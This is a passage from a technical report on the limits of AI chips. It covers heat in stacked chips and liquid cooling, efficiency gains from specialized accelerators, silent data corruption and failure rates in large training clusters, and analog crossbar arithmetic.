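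The finest connections require bonding whole wafers, so the manufacturer can't discard faulty chips first. If each layer yields 82 percent, like the smaller chiplets in the table, two layers yield 67 percent and four yield 44 percent. Stacking wafers therefore loses the yield advantage of chiplets, unless the design includes spare parts or simpler layers yield better. Every layer also has the same area, so any area the designer can't fill is wasted. Brunion and colleagues add that existing design software can't divide a circuit among such layers. Semiconductor Engineering's *CMOS 2.0* reports that manufacturers would have to inspect each layer as they build the stack, to keep bonding faults from accumulating.

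### How hot a 1,000-watt chip gets

Heat flux is power divided by the area it passes through. Thermal resistance, R, is the number of degrees by which a part warms for each watt that flows out of it, so for a power P the temperature rise is

ΔT = P × R.

A 1,000-watt chip with an area of 8 square centimeters, about the size of an H100, has an average heat flux of 125 watts per square centimeter. If the total thermal resistance between the transistors and the cooling water is 0.035 degrees Celsius per watt, the chip runs 35 degrees hotter than the water, so 40-degree water keeps it at 75 degrees. Electronics Cooling's *In-Package Direct-on-Chip Liquid Cooling with Lid-Compatible Manifold* (2025) gives 80 degrees as the limit for reliable operation, so at that water temperature the resistance can be at most 0.04 degrees per watt. Real chips also have hot spots, where the flux can approach 1,000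 watts per square centimeter.

Now stack a second 1,000-watt chip on the first and cool the pair from above. The same 8 square centimeters must pass 2,000 watts, so the rise across the cooler doubles to 70 degrees and the upper chip reaches 110. The lower chip is hotter still, because its heat has to cross the upper one. For N layers that each produce a power P, with a cooler of resistance R and a resistance r between neighboring layers, the bottom layer's temperature rise is

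ΔT = N × P × R + ½N(N − 1) × P × r.

A better cooler reduces only the heat sink's thermal resistance, while the stack's internal resistance grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Rich, Demirel and colleagues calculate in *The Future of Cooling 3D ICs* that in a stack of four AI accelerators, the internal resistance is already eight times that of an advanced heat sink. Much of this internal resistance comes from the insulator around the wires, which conducts heat very poorly.

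The Stanford group's remedy combines vertical copper columns with a film of diamond, which conducts heat about 500 times as well as the usual insulator. In a test with a heater 30 micrometers across, the heater reached 304 degrees with silicon dioxide and 48 degrees with the new structure. In simulations based on these measurements, a chip could have 12 accelerator layers instead of 3 and stay below 125 degrees. The copper columns would add about 5.5 percent to the chip's area.

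### Why memory makes stacking harder

DRAM tolerates little heat because its cells leak charge faster as they warm and need more frequent refreshing. This is a problem for one of the most attractive stacks, which places HBM directly on top of a GPU. imec simulated such a stack running AI training, and TechRadar's *HBM-on-GPU set to power the next revolution in AI accelerators* reports a peak GPU temperature of 141.7 degrees, compared with 69.1 when the memory sat beside the GPU under the same cooling.

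imec got the peak down to 70.8 degrees by removing the bottom chip of each HBM stack, merging memory stacks, cooling the package from both sides and slowing the GPU. Halving the clock speed accounted for the drop from 120 to below 100 degrees and made training 28 percent slower, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM on GPU architectures* (2025). imec still expects more work per unit of package area than from today's arrangement, because several GPUs with their memory on top would fit in one package. These results are all simulations.

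### How much power packages and racks use

The H100 uses 700 watts and the B200 about 1,000. *DeepStack* (2026) gives Rubin's heat flux as at least 134 watts per square centimeter. At that heat flux, a package with two chips near the reticle limit produces about 2.1 kilowatts, and the 72 GPUs in a rack produce about 155 kilowatts, excluding other equipment. ServeTheHome estimates that the three wafers in a Cerebras CS-4 use about 160 kilowatts. Their heat flux, 117 watts per square centimeter, is slightly below Rubin's because the heat is spread over a much larger area.

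In 2025 Nvidia announced a 600-kilowatt rack for 2027. In a 14-reticle package, ten processor chips at Rubin's heat flux would use about 11 kilowatts, and the memory would use another 2 or 3.

### From fans to channels in the silicon

A liter of water carries away about 3,500 times as much heat as a liter of air for the same temperature rise. If the coolant warms by 14 degrees, removing 1,000 watts takes 1 liter of water per minute or about 3,500 liters of air per minute. The table compares cooling methods by the heat flux they have removed.

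| Method | Heat flux (W/cm²) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Air with a large heat sink | 86 | H100 servers |
| Boiling immersion fluid on a plain surface | 15–20 | typical limit |
| Cold plate | 134 | Rubin, in production |
| Water jets on the chip | 300 | 2025 experiment |
| Channels in the silicon, several chips | 400 | 2026 experiment |
| Channels and jets in the silicon | 3,000 | laboratory test chip |

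Air cooling is close to its limit, according to *A review of simulation, measurement techniques, and development in chip thermal design* (Zhou, Zhou and Yue, 2026). Liquid cooling can use a cold plate, which is a metal block with water channels that sits on top of the package, or immersion, which puts whole servers in an insulating liquid. In two-phase immersion, the liquid boils on the hot parts, and cooling and other overheads can add as little as 1 percent to a data center's power, according to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026). Above a certain heat flux, though, vapor covers the surface and insulates it, so a powerful chip needs a metal plate to spread its heat over a larger area.

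The newest methods bring water to the silicon itself, which eliminates the layers of material under a cold plate. In the 2025 Electronics Cooling experiment, 25 small nozzles sprayed water onto a 1-square-centimeter heater. The heater stayed below 80 degrees at 300 watts per square centimeter as long as the flow exceeded 1.25 liters per minute. Its temperature rose about 0.1 degrees above the water's for each watt per square centimeter. At that resistance, the 1,000-watt chip would run only about 13 degrees above the water, instead of 35. TSMC has removed more than 3 kilowatts from a package by running water directly over the silicon.

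*Synergistic thermal management of heterogeneous 2.5D integration* describes the 2026 experiment, in which several chips in one package had channels etched into them. The channels removed 948 watts in total and kept the temperature rise below 80 degrees at up to 400 watts per square centimeter. Microsoft has run a server with channels etched into the back of its chip. Bolgar reports in *AI chips are getting hotter* that this method removed heat up to three times as well as a cold plate and cut the maximum temperature rise inside a GPU by 65 percent.

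Engineers at Peking University removed 3,000 watts of heat per square centimeter using a device with three etched layers, one to distribute water, one to form it into jets and one to carry it away. Pumping took 0.9 watts per square centimeter, or 0.03 percent of the heat removed. At 1,000 watts per square centimeter, the chip warmed by at most 65 degrees, according to Electronics For You's *Three-layer microfluidic device cools small electronics*. An earlier design by another group, described in EPFL's *Microfluidic Cooling*, removed 1,700 watts per square centimeter.

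These experiments used test chips with built-in heaters, but a data center would have to keep the channels working for years. Channels as narrow as a hair can clog, deeper ones weaken the silicon, and the package must never leak. Microsoft went through four designs in a year and is still studying how to use the method in its future chips.

### A ceiling or a cost?

Heat mainly adds to the cost of a chip with a single layer of transistors. The laboratory record for water cooling is 22 times Rubin's heat flux, and the water needs little pumping. In stacked chips, heat limits the number of layers. How many are possible depends on how much power each layer uses and how well the materials between them conduct heat. Memory can be stacked on low-power logic long before several accelerators can run at full speed in one stack.

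Better cooling hardly changes how much heat a computation produces. A cooler chip leaks a little less current, but operators often prefer to cool with warm water because they save the energy needed to chill it. With any cooling method, the operator still pays for the electricity, and a data center can't run more chips than its power supply allows.

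## How much more can specialized chips gain?

Accelerators became popular partly because they offered a use for dark silicon, the transistors that a chip doesn't have enough power to run.

### The forecast of dark chips

*Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) combined three models to predict how much multicore processors could improve. The first took the speed, voltage and capacitance of future transistors from an industry roadmap that reached 8 nanometers in 2024. The second used data on 152 processors to find the least power and area a core needs to reach a given speed. The third calculated how fast many such cores would run 12 benchmark programs, allowing for the parts of each program that can't run in parallel. For each generation of transistors, the researchers added cores until the chip reached its limit on power (125 watts) or area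 (111 square millimeters), or until adding more no longer improved performance.

By 8 nanometers, more than half of the core area would have to stay off. Five doublings should make processors 32 times as fast, but the average gain would be only 7.9-fold, or 3.7-fold with more cautious assumptions about transistors. Power is only part of the problem, since 8 of the 12 programs would become no more than 10 times faster even with practically unlimited power.

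Ordinary processors did stagnate, but large chips didn't have to keep as many transistors off as predicted. The roadmap had assumed that clocks would be nearly four times as fast at 8 nanometers, or almost 12 gigahertz for one Intel processor. Clocks stayed at a few gigahertz, so more transistors could stay on. With 132 of its 144 cores enabled, the H100 uses about 0.9 watts per square millimeter, while the forecast allowed 1.1 for the cores.

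Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) disputed the forecast the same year in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*. Twice as many cores at half the clock speed can do the same work for the same power, and slower cores can also run at a lower voltage, which saves power. This only helps if the work divides well among many cores, as it does in neural networks and graphics. For the one graphics program that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried, the best 8-nanometer chip had 4,864 cores and was only 8 percent dark.

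Other researchers used the forecast to argue for specialization. If a chip has more transistors than it can power at once, it can devote some of them to circuits that do one job efficiently and switch them on only for that job. Hardavellas (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon*, proposed filling chips with such specialized cores.

### Where specialization saves energy

Before a processor does any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it applies to. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules on a GPU, with all energies scaled to a 45-nanometer process. The table uses his figures to show how the overhead shrinks when one instruction controls more operations.

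| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (pJ) | Total per operation (pJ) | Overhead, share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 2 | 1.5 | 15.8 | 95% |
| Four multiplications and additions | 8 | 6 | 4.5 | 83% |
| Product of two 4×4 tables | 128 | 110 | 1.1 | 21% |

The overhead is much larger on a general-purpose processor, which also predicts what the program will do next and sometimes discards work based on a wrong prediction. Dally's example is an ARM core that uses 250 picojoules per instruction, about 8,000 times the energy of the 16-bit addition itself. Slides from Stanford University show that control circuits take up 30 percent of the area of an Intel processor core but only 2 percent of the area of Google's second TPU.

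The grid of multipliers in a TPU is a systolic array, a design that H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson described in 1979. In a common version, each multiplier holds a weight. Inputs enter at one edge and move along the rows, one multiplier per clock tick, while partial sums move down the columns. In a 128-by-128 grid, the chip reads each input once and uses it 128 times, without a separate instruction for each multiplication. This local reuse saves energy because most of the energy used to read a large SRAM goes into moving the number across the chip.

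Halving the number of bits in each number halves the energy needed to move it. It also cuts the energy needed to multiply two numbers to about a quarter, because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other.

### Which gains can happen again?

Dally divides Nvidia's progress into separate factors. The 2012–2022 column comes from the 2023 talk, and the 2012–2024 column comes from *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024).

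| Source of speed | 2012–2022 | 2012–2024 | Room for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16× | 32× | Two more halvings reach 1 bit |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | About 1.1× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× | 3–4× in 12 years at TSMC's planned pace |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | Depends on the model |
| Two chips per package | – | 2× | Yes, for more money and power |
| All together | 1,000× | 4,800× | |

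Energy efficiency rose by a factor of 1,250, less than speed did, because the newest package also draws about four times as much power. Excluding the effects of number format and sparsity, the gain was only about 20-fold in 12 years, or a doubling every 2.8 years.

The gain from complex instructions is nearly used up. In a June talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally (2026) put the remaining overhead at about 11 percent. The National Academies' earlier workshop report, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), gives less than 10 percent. Removing all of this overhead would raise efficiency by little more than a tenth.

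Number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 4, and the savings are already getting smaller. Dally counts a fourfold saving for each of the first two halvings but only a twofold saving for the step from 8 bits to 4. Nvidia's 4-bit format also needs an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, so it takes 4.5 bits per number.

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Since the A100, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip two weights in every group of four if those two are zero. Developers set the smallest weights to zero and retrain the model to compensate. Nvidia's advertised speeds often assume sparsity, but SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says nobody uses it. Without it, the H100's FP16 speed falls from 1,979 to 989 trillion operations per second.

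In 2024 Dally forecast a further tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, but gave no date. If that gain took 12 years, these sources would raise efficiency by 21 percent a year, compared with 81 percent a year from all sources between 2012 and 2024.

### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, asked how much accelerators owe to design and how much to better transistors. They used data on 2,613 processors and GPUs to estimate how fast or efficient a chip should be, given its manufacturing process, size, power and clock speed. Then they calculated

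design gain = total gain / gain expected from the transistors.

For example, Bitcoin miners are chips that repeat one fixed calculation. Their speed per square millimeter rose 510-fold in less than four years, but better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, leaving a factor of 1.7 for improvements in design. The table lists the speed gains in all four cases, followed by the further gains that Fuchs and Wentzlaff projected for 5-nanometer chips. FPGAs are chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure.

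| Chips | Total speed gain | Design gain | Projected further speed | Projected further efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin miners | 510× | 1.7× | 2–20× | 1.4–5× |
| Video decoders | 64× | below 1× for the fastest | 3–130× | 1.2–14× |
| GPUs running games | 13–16× | 1.0–1.6× | 1.4–2.5× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Neural networks on FPGAs | 9–24× | up to 6× | 2.1–3.4× | 2.7–3.5× |

Switching to a new kind of chip brought a large one-time gain. The best dedicated Bitcoin-mining chip did about 600,000 times as much work per unit of area as an old general-purpose processor, but only about 600 times as much as the first dedicated mining chip. Chips for neural networks gained the most from better design, because researchers were still finding better ways to run the networks. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected these gains to level off as the field matured. They argued that progress would slow sharply once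 transistors stopped improving, because there are only so many ways to arrange a fixed calculation on a fixed number of transistors.

The method may understate how much designers contribute. It attributes the whole benefit of extra parallel units to transistors, though keeping all the units on a larger chip in use takes considerable design work. The projections also treat 5 nanometers as the last node, but manufacturers have since moved on to N3 and N2. Each projected range reflects uncertainty about whether returns from better transistors diminish, with the low end being the estimate if they do.

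Nvidia's accelerators allow a rough test of how much chip design improves efficiency when the number format stays the same. The P100 of 2016 used 14 picojoules per FP16 operation. The A100 of 2020 used 1.3, based on the 312 trillion operations per second and 400 watts listed in slides from the ACM, a computing society. The B200 of 2024 uses 0.44. The transistor gains below come from process estimates in *Defying Moore*, an article on specialized chips, and the design gain is the rest of the improvement.

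| Change | Total efficiency gain | From transistors | From design |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to A100, 2016–2020 | 11× | 2.1× | 5× |
| A100 to B200, 2020–2024 | 2.9× | 1.4× | 2× |

Design gains therefore slowed but didn't stop, which fits diminishing returns better than a hard limit. The first period included the one-time introduction of instructions that multiply whole tables of numbers. Part of the second period's gain came from using more silicon. The B200 has two large chips where the H100 has one, but it draws only about 1.4 times the power, so each chip can run at a more efficient speed.

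### Have designers taken the easy gains?

In January 2026 slides from Stanford University, the computer architect John Hennessy wrote that the easy gains were "largely harvested" and that further progress would need new algorithms, models and architectures as well as better technology. Dally partly agrees. At the National Academies workshop, he said that most of the gains from number formats and complex instructions had already been made, but in June 2026 he said there was still room for "a bunch of doublings".

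Dally expects formats to go well below 4 bits. Data compression can store numbers in less than one bit each on average by giving common values very short codes. This would reduce memory traffic, but the chip would have to decode the numbers before multiplying them. A chip could also store the logarithm of each number, which turns multiplication into addition. At 4 bits, the largest rounding error is 9 percent with logarithms and 13 percent with a floating-point format. Adding logarithmic numbers is harder, but a chip can sum thousands of products in a few groups and convert only the group totals.

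Reducing the energy used by arithmetic has a limited effect by itself. In one of Nvidia's research accelerators, arithmetic used 47 percent of the energy, so eliminating that use entirely would improve efficiency less than twofold. Shorter number formats can improve efficiency more because they also reduce data movement.

Sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero, could in principle yield larger gains. About a decade ago, Dally and Song Han found that they could remove most of the connections in some neural networks without losing accuracy. But the remaining weights are scattered irregularly, and finding and matching them can take more work than the skipped multiplications save. One of Nvidia's research chips failed for this reason.

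Another Nvidia test chip reached 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, nearly five times the B200's advertised figure of about 20 trillion. A factor of about 2.3 came from running at 0.46 volts instead of today's 0.7 volts, which also makes the clock much slower. The chip was also only 0.15 square millimeters in area, with no HBM or long-distance links to power.

*Defying Moore* makes the more ambitious claim that a specialized 12-nanometer chip could outperform the 7-nanometer A100 and the 5-nanometer H100. The chip's design, Galileo, leaves out GPU hardware that neural networks don't need and sends data to the arithmetic units without waiting for a request. The article also estimates that moving from 12 to 3 nanometers would make language models at most 2.9 times faster. Arithmetic would become 14.5 times faster, but 26 percent of the running time depends on memory bandwidth, which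 the move wouldn't improve. These results come from models and simulations, so they are weaker evidence than measurements from a working chip.

Software can also bring a chip closer to its peak. NVIDIA made the H100 two and a half to three times faster on standard tests in six months without changing the hardware. A presentation by NVIDIA (2026) quotes an analyst who expects Vera Rubin systems to deliver ten times their predecessor's inference throughput per watt. This figure is a forecast from marketing material, and it covers whole systems rather than arithmetic alone.

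A chip could save more if one model's weights were built into its circuits. For the earlier 70-billion-weight model, this would eliminate 98 percent of memory reads with a single user but only 24 percent with 133 users, because each user's context must still be read from memory. At one transistor per bit, the 8-bit weights alone would need 560 billion transistors, the same number as in seven H100s. *Defying Moore* gives 18 months as a typical time to develop a chip, by which point the model may be out of date. Vivienne Sze of MIT told the National Academies workshop that designers often avoid fixing models in hardware because the models' weights and structures differ so much.

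AI-assisted design could make specialized chips cheaper and quicker to develop. Designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years, according to Dally's *NUS120* talk. Dally says an engineer could write the core circuit for a specialized calculation in an afternoon, but that the memory system, network and programmable processors around it are the hard part. If AI did much of this work, specialized chips could become worthwhile for smaller markets, and designers could respond sooner when algorithms change. For a fixed calculation, though, AI would only bring chips closer to Fuchs and Wentzlaff's limit.

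## What do faulty transistors cost at large scale?

As individual chips improve more slowly, adding computing power increasingly requires more chips. A training run usually stops when any one chip fails, and a chip can also return wrong answers that nobody notices. Designers prevent most faults with safety margins that use extra energy and chip area, and operators lose time to the rest.

### Why transistors differ, age and flip

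Manufacturers adjust silicon's electrical properties by adding impurity atoms called dopants. The channel of a flat transistor measuring 30 by 30 by 20 nanometers might contain 90 dopants. They land at random, so the number varies between transistors by about √90, or roughly 10 percent, and the threshold voltage varies with it. In a channel with ten times the volume, the number would vary by 3 percent. Fins and nanosheets need few dopants in the channel, but their edges are still uneven. The 0.6-nanometer variation in fin width is 11 percent of a 5.5-nanometer fin.

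A chip has to work with its worst transistors as well as its average ones. If threshold voltages follow a bell curve, the highest of 80 billion is about 6.7 standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of 20 millivolts, that difference is 0.13 volts, nearly a fifth of a 0.7-volt supply.

Transistors also change with use. Charge gets trapped in the insulator under the gate, which raises the threshold voltage and slows the transistor. Current gradually pushes metal atoms along the wires. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar et al., 2021) notes that the busiest parts of a processor can wear out faster than the rest.

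Stray particles cause soft errors, which change a bit without damaging the transistor. The particles are mostly neutrons from cosmic rays and alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in the package. A particle that deposits a million electronvolts in silicon frees about 280,000 electrons. A circuit with a capacitance of one femtofarad at 0.7 volts stores the charge of only 4,400 electrons, so collecting 2 percent of those freed by the particle is enough to flip its bit.

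### What the safety margins cost

Designers set the supply voltage high enough for slow, aged transistors to switch on time even when the voltage dips. If the average circuit would work at 0.64 volts but the chip runs at 0.70, each switching operation uses 20 percent more energy.

Designers give up more speed or energy for the margin as the supply voltage falls. Suppose the normal threshold is 0.3 volts and one transistor's is 0.05 volts higher. At a supply of 0.7 volts, that transistor carries about an eighth less current than a normal one. At 0.4 volts it carries half as much, so the designer has to slow the whole chip or raise the voltage again. Variation is one reason chips can't save energy by running just above the threshold.

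Memory can correct many of its own errors. A common code adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, enough to correct one flipped bit or detect two. Dixit and colleagues cite an estimate of 50,000 soft errors per billion hours for an unprotected SRAM, and a 1,000-fold reduction with error correction. At those rates, 100,000 such memories would together produce an error every 12 minutes without correction and one about every eight days with it.

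Spares add little circuitry to a design that repeats the same unit many times. Jouppi and colleagues report that Google's Ironwood chip has a redundant row in its matrix unit. In a grid of 256 rows, one extra row makes the grid 0.4 percent larger. But spares only help once someone knows which part is faulty, and arithmetic errors are hard to detect. An arithmetic unit produces a new number instead of returning the one it was given, as a memory should, so checking the result takes more computation.

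### Wrong answers without a warning

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns a wrong answer without signaling an error. The usual cause is a defect or wear, not the thermal noise that limits an ideal switch.

Meta, then called Facebook, and Google published the first large disclosures of defective processors in 2021. At Meta, engineers investigating a database that was losing files traced the losses to core 59 of one machine. To work out a file's size, the core had to calculate 1.1^53 and drop the fraction, which gives 156. It returned 0 every time, so the software treated the file as empty and skipped it. The same core calculated 1.1^52 correctly. Dixit and colleagues at Meta ran a library of tests on hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors with such defects.

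Google's engineers noticed the problem because certain cores kept disrupting work across their fleet. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) calls these cores "mercurial" and reports a few per several thousand machines. *How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable* (Meta, 2025) gives a similar rate for silent corruption, about one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for soft errors. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would contain about 100 defective ones.

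The most detailed study of faulty accelerators comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the company's clusters. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the defects. Another 35 percent appeared within six months and 40 percent after about a year, which suggests ageing. Temperature, clock speed and memory-error counts looked normal. Some GPUs made an error every time the team repeated the calculation that had exposed them, while others did so as rarely as once in 100 million repeats.

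The errors also depended on the number format. Four of the GPUs made mistakes when multiplying matrices in FP32 or FP64, but all four were correct in both 16-bit formats tested. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the larger circuits for long formats have more places to fail. This is mildly encouraging for AI, which mostly uses short formats, but four GPUs are a small sample. However, Meta expects each error in a short format to do more harm, because every bit carries more information.

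### How often a large cluster stops

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. About 78 percent had confirmed or suspected hardware causes, and six were silent data corruption. The overall rate was about one interruption per GPU every six years. At the same rate, a training run on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 30 minutes.

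To avoid starting over, operators regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything else needed to resume. If saving takes a time s, the interval between saves is t, restarting takes R and failures are M apart on average, the share of time lost is roughly

s/t + t/2M + R/M.

The first term is the time spent saving, the second is the work lost since the last save, and the third is the time spent restarting. The sum of the first two is smallest when t = √(2sM). Suppose saving takes 10 seconds and restarting takes 10 minutes. At Llama 3's failure rate, the best interval between saves is about 8 minutes and the loss is just under 10 percent, which is consistent with Meta's report that at least 90 percent of the time was useful. With 100,000 GPUs, the best interval is about 3 minutes and the loss is more than 40 percent, mostly from restarting.

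Meta's newer estimate is worse, at one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a projection of 14 minutes for 131,072 GPUs, which is about the same rate per chip. Restarting the whole job takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave as little as 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent, for training.

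To shorten stalls, Salpekar and colleagues divide the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs and give each group a complete copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the others keep training. On 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3, which would raise useful time to 80 percent. The amount of training data in each step varies as a result, but in tests on 256 GPUs this had no significant effect on the final model.

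Google uses a similar method. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a failure now delays training by tens of seconds instead of 10 minutes or more, and training continues at about 97 percent of full speed while the failed part recovers. ByteDance has focused on detecting failures sooner. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports detecting most faults within 2 to 60 seconds, compared with about 10 minutes for the standard software. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 97 percent of ByteDance's training time is useful as a result.

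| Training | Chips | Useful time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 | over 90% |
| ByteDance, 2025 | 9,600 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | several pods of 8,960 | 93% |
| Meta, 2026 | about 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, restarting everything | 100,000 | 44% (estimate) |
| Meta, restarting one group | 100,000 | 80% (estimate) |

Meta's 32,000-GPU job was twice the size of Llama 3's and lost less time, partly because engineers had become quicker to remove malfunctioning GPUs. Faulty GPU arithmetic used to be the leading cause of interruptions but now accounts for 7 percent of them. Faulty high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now the leading cause, at 23 percent.

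### When corruption spoils a model

In each training step, every machine calculates a gradient, which indicates how to adjust the model's weights. The machines then combine their gradients, so one machine's error reaches all of them. If the error produces an invalid number, that value spreads through later calculations and can halt the cluster, which engineers notice. But in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Tung, Huang and colleagues simulated faults in the circuits of a data-center GPU and found that only 1 percent of silent corruptions produced infinite or invalid numbers, while the rest looked like ordinary data.

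In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured how real hardware defects affect training. They paired each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. All operations ran in a fixed order, so any difference came from the faulty hardware. In a single step, the error never exceeded 5.1 percent of the size of the correct gradient.

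Over many steps, the faulty machines' weights drifted away from the healthy ones', but the training loss, the usual measure of a model's error, was nearly identical. The team also fine-tuned an existing model on multiple-choice questions. Most results from the faulty machines were as accurate as the healthy machine's, and the answers differed no more than if the training data had come in another order. Many different sets of final weights worked well, and small errors led training to a different one.

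On one set of questions, the loss jumped on three of the machines. Two had time to recover, but on the third the jump came near the end of training, and the finished model got every question wrong. The healthy machine's model got 91 percent right. Damage was easier to see in this experiment than it would be in a large cluster, because each faulty machine trained its model alone. Combining gradients from thousands of machines dilutes a small error, but a very large one can still be large after averaging. An error of ten million averaged over 2,000 machines is still 5,000. In one Meta case, 32 neighboring weights out of 2 trillion jumped by more than ten million.

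Corruption causes a small share of interruptions but takes a lot of work to trace. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, it and other numerical faults caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5 percent. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and each investigation took from several hours to several days. ByteDance restarted one run ten times from the same checkpoint, and six of the restarts went wrong, at different steps. A software bug would usually have appeared at the same step each time. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a defect visibly affects one step in 10,000, finding it by ordinary re-running takes 2.9 times as much computing as the entire training run.

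### Finding the bad chips

Testing in service catches defects that factory tests miss. In its post on silent errors, Meta (2022) compares two kinds of test for ordinary processors. Tests lasting a fraction of a second, run alongside normal work, found 70 percent of the known defects in 15 days. Tests lasting minutes, run during maintenance, took about six months to find the same 70 percent but found another 23 percent that the short tests missed. Only the short tests found the remaining 7 percent.

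For GPUs in training, Zheng and colleagues compared methods on devices they had confirmed as defective. The costs are extra running time.

| Method | Defective GPUs found | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard stress test | 20% | GPU out of service |
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% | GPU out of service |
| Watching the loss and gradients | 25% | none |
| Checking stored training values against calculated bounds | 50% | 1% |
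| Replaying the same work on two halves of the cluster | 100% | under 4% during replay |
| Comparing every intermediate number | 100% | over 1,000% |

ByteDance developed its own replay method. When a run looks suspicious, the software returns to the latest checkpoint, gives both halves of the cluster the same data, and compares short codes calculated from the numbers that pass between stages. Healthy GPUs produce results that match bit for bit, provided they always add numbers in the same order. Training can resume within an hour. The 100 percent figure overstates how well the method works, because it leaves out defects that never cause suspicion. In a test with artificial errors, the method found 91 percent of them.

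Checksums can catch some errors in matrix products with little extra computation. If C is the product of tables A and B, adding up the columns of A and multiplying the result by B must give the column sums of C. For tables of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, this check adds about 0.05 percent more operations. But rounding makes the two results differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so the test needs a tolerance, and errors smaller than that can go undetected. Ma and colleagues found that checksums did not detect corruption reliably. Checksums also leave other operations unprotected, and the first error appeared in plain matrix products on only 17 percent of Zheng and colleagues' GPUs.

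Recomputing everything would catch more errors but double the work. Ma and colleagues suggest a spare group of machines that repeats one other group's work at each step. With 100 groups, the spare group adds 1 percent to the hardware and checks each group once every 100 steps. Ironwood does something similar inside the chip, repeating a random sample of vector operations in slots that would otherwise be idle. Jouppi and colleagues say this does not reduce performance and has found defective chips that every other test missed.

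### How large can a cluster get?

Faults set a limit on cluster size only for a given restart time. If one chip causes a failure every K minutes on average, N chips fail every K/N minutes, and the useful work they do is proportional to

N × (1 − RN/K).

Total work done is highest at N = K/2R, where N is the number of GPUs, R is the minutes lost to each failure, and K is N times the minutes between failures. Meta's estimate of 18 minutes between failures for 100,000 GPUs makes K 1.8 million. With a 10-minute restart, the best size is 90,000 GPUs. At that size they spend half their time restarting, and adding more would reduce the total work done. With a 3-minute stall, the best size is 300,000 GPUs.

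Software can raise the limit further by making most failures harmless. *SPARe* (2026) proposes giving each part of the work to more than one group of GPUs, so that training can continue when a group fails. In simulations of 600,000 H100s, where Llama 3's failure rate would mean an interruption every 5 minutes, this method improved training time by 40 to 50 percent over the alternatives. Nobody has reported a real run of that size.

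For now, faults slow large runs but don't limit their size. They take up about 3 to 7 percent of running time in the 2025 and 2026 runs, and would take up about 20 percent at 100,000 GPUs with Meta's partial restarts. Voltage margins and error correction add further overhead, even on a single chip.

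## Can light or analog circuits do the arithmetic for less energy?

Running a neural network mostly means multiplying tables of weights by columns of inputs. Naveen Verma, chief executive of the chip startup EnCharge, says this makes up 95 to 99 percent of the operations (Peddie, 2026, *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*). A digital chip breaks each product into separate multiplications and additions, each of which switches many transistors. An analog device represents numbers as voltages, currents or brightness, and can produce the whole product in a single physical step.

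### Multiplying with resistors

A memory crossbar is a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell acts as a resistor, and its conductance G (the inverse of resistance) represents a weight. Voltages on the rows represent the inputs. By Ohm's law, a cell with voltage V across it passes a current GV, which is the weight times the input. The currents from the cells in a column flow into the same wire, so they add up.

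Here is a two-by-two example. A conductance of 1 microsiemens (µS) passes 1 microampere (µA) per volt.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.1 V | 10 µS passes 1 µA | 20 µS passes 2 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.2 V | 30 µS passes 6 µA | 40 µS passes 8 µA |
| Total current | 7 µA | 10 µA |

Both totals appear as soon as the voltages settle. The four cells turn 3.1 microwatts into heat, so a reading that lasts 10 nanoseconds uses 31 femtojoules. With one multiplication and one addition per weight, that is about 4 femtojoules per operation. Nvidia's B200 uses about 50 femtojoules per operation at its advertised 4-bit speed, though that figure covers the whole chip.

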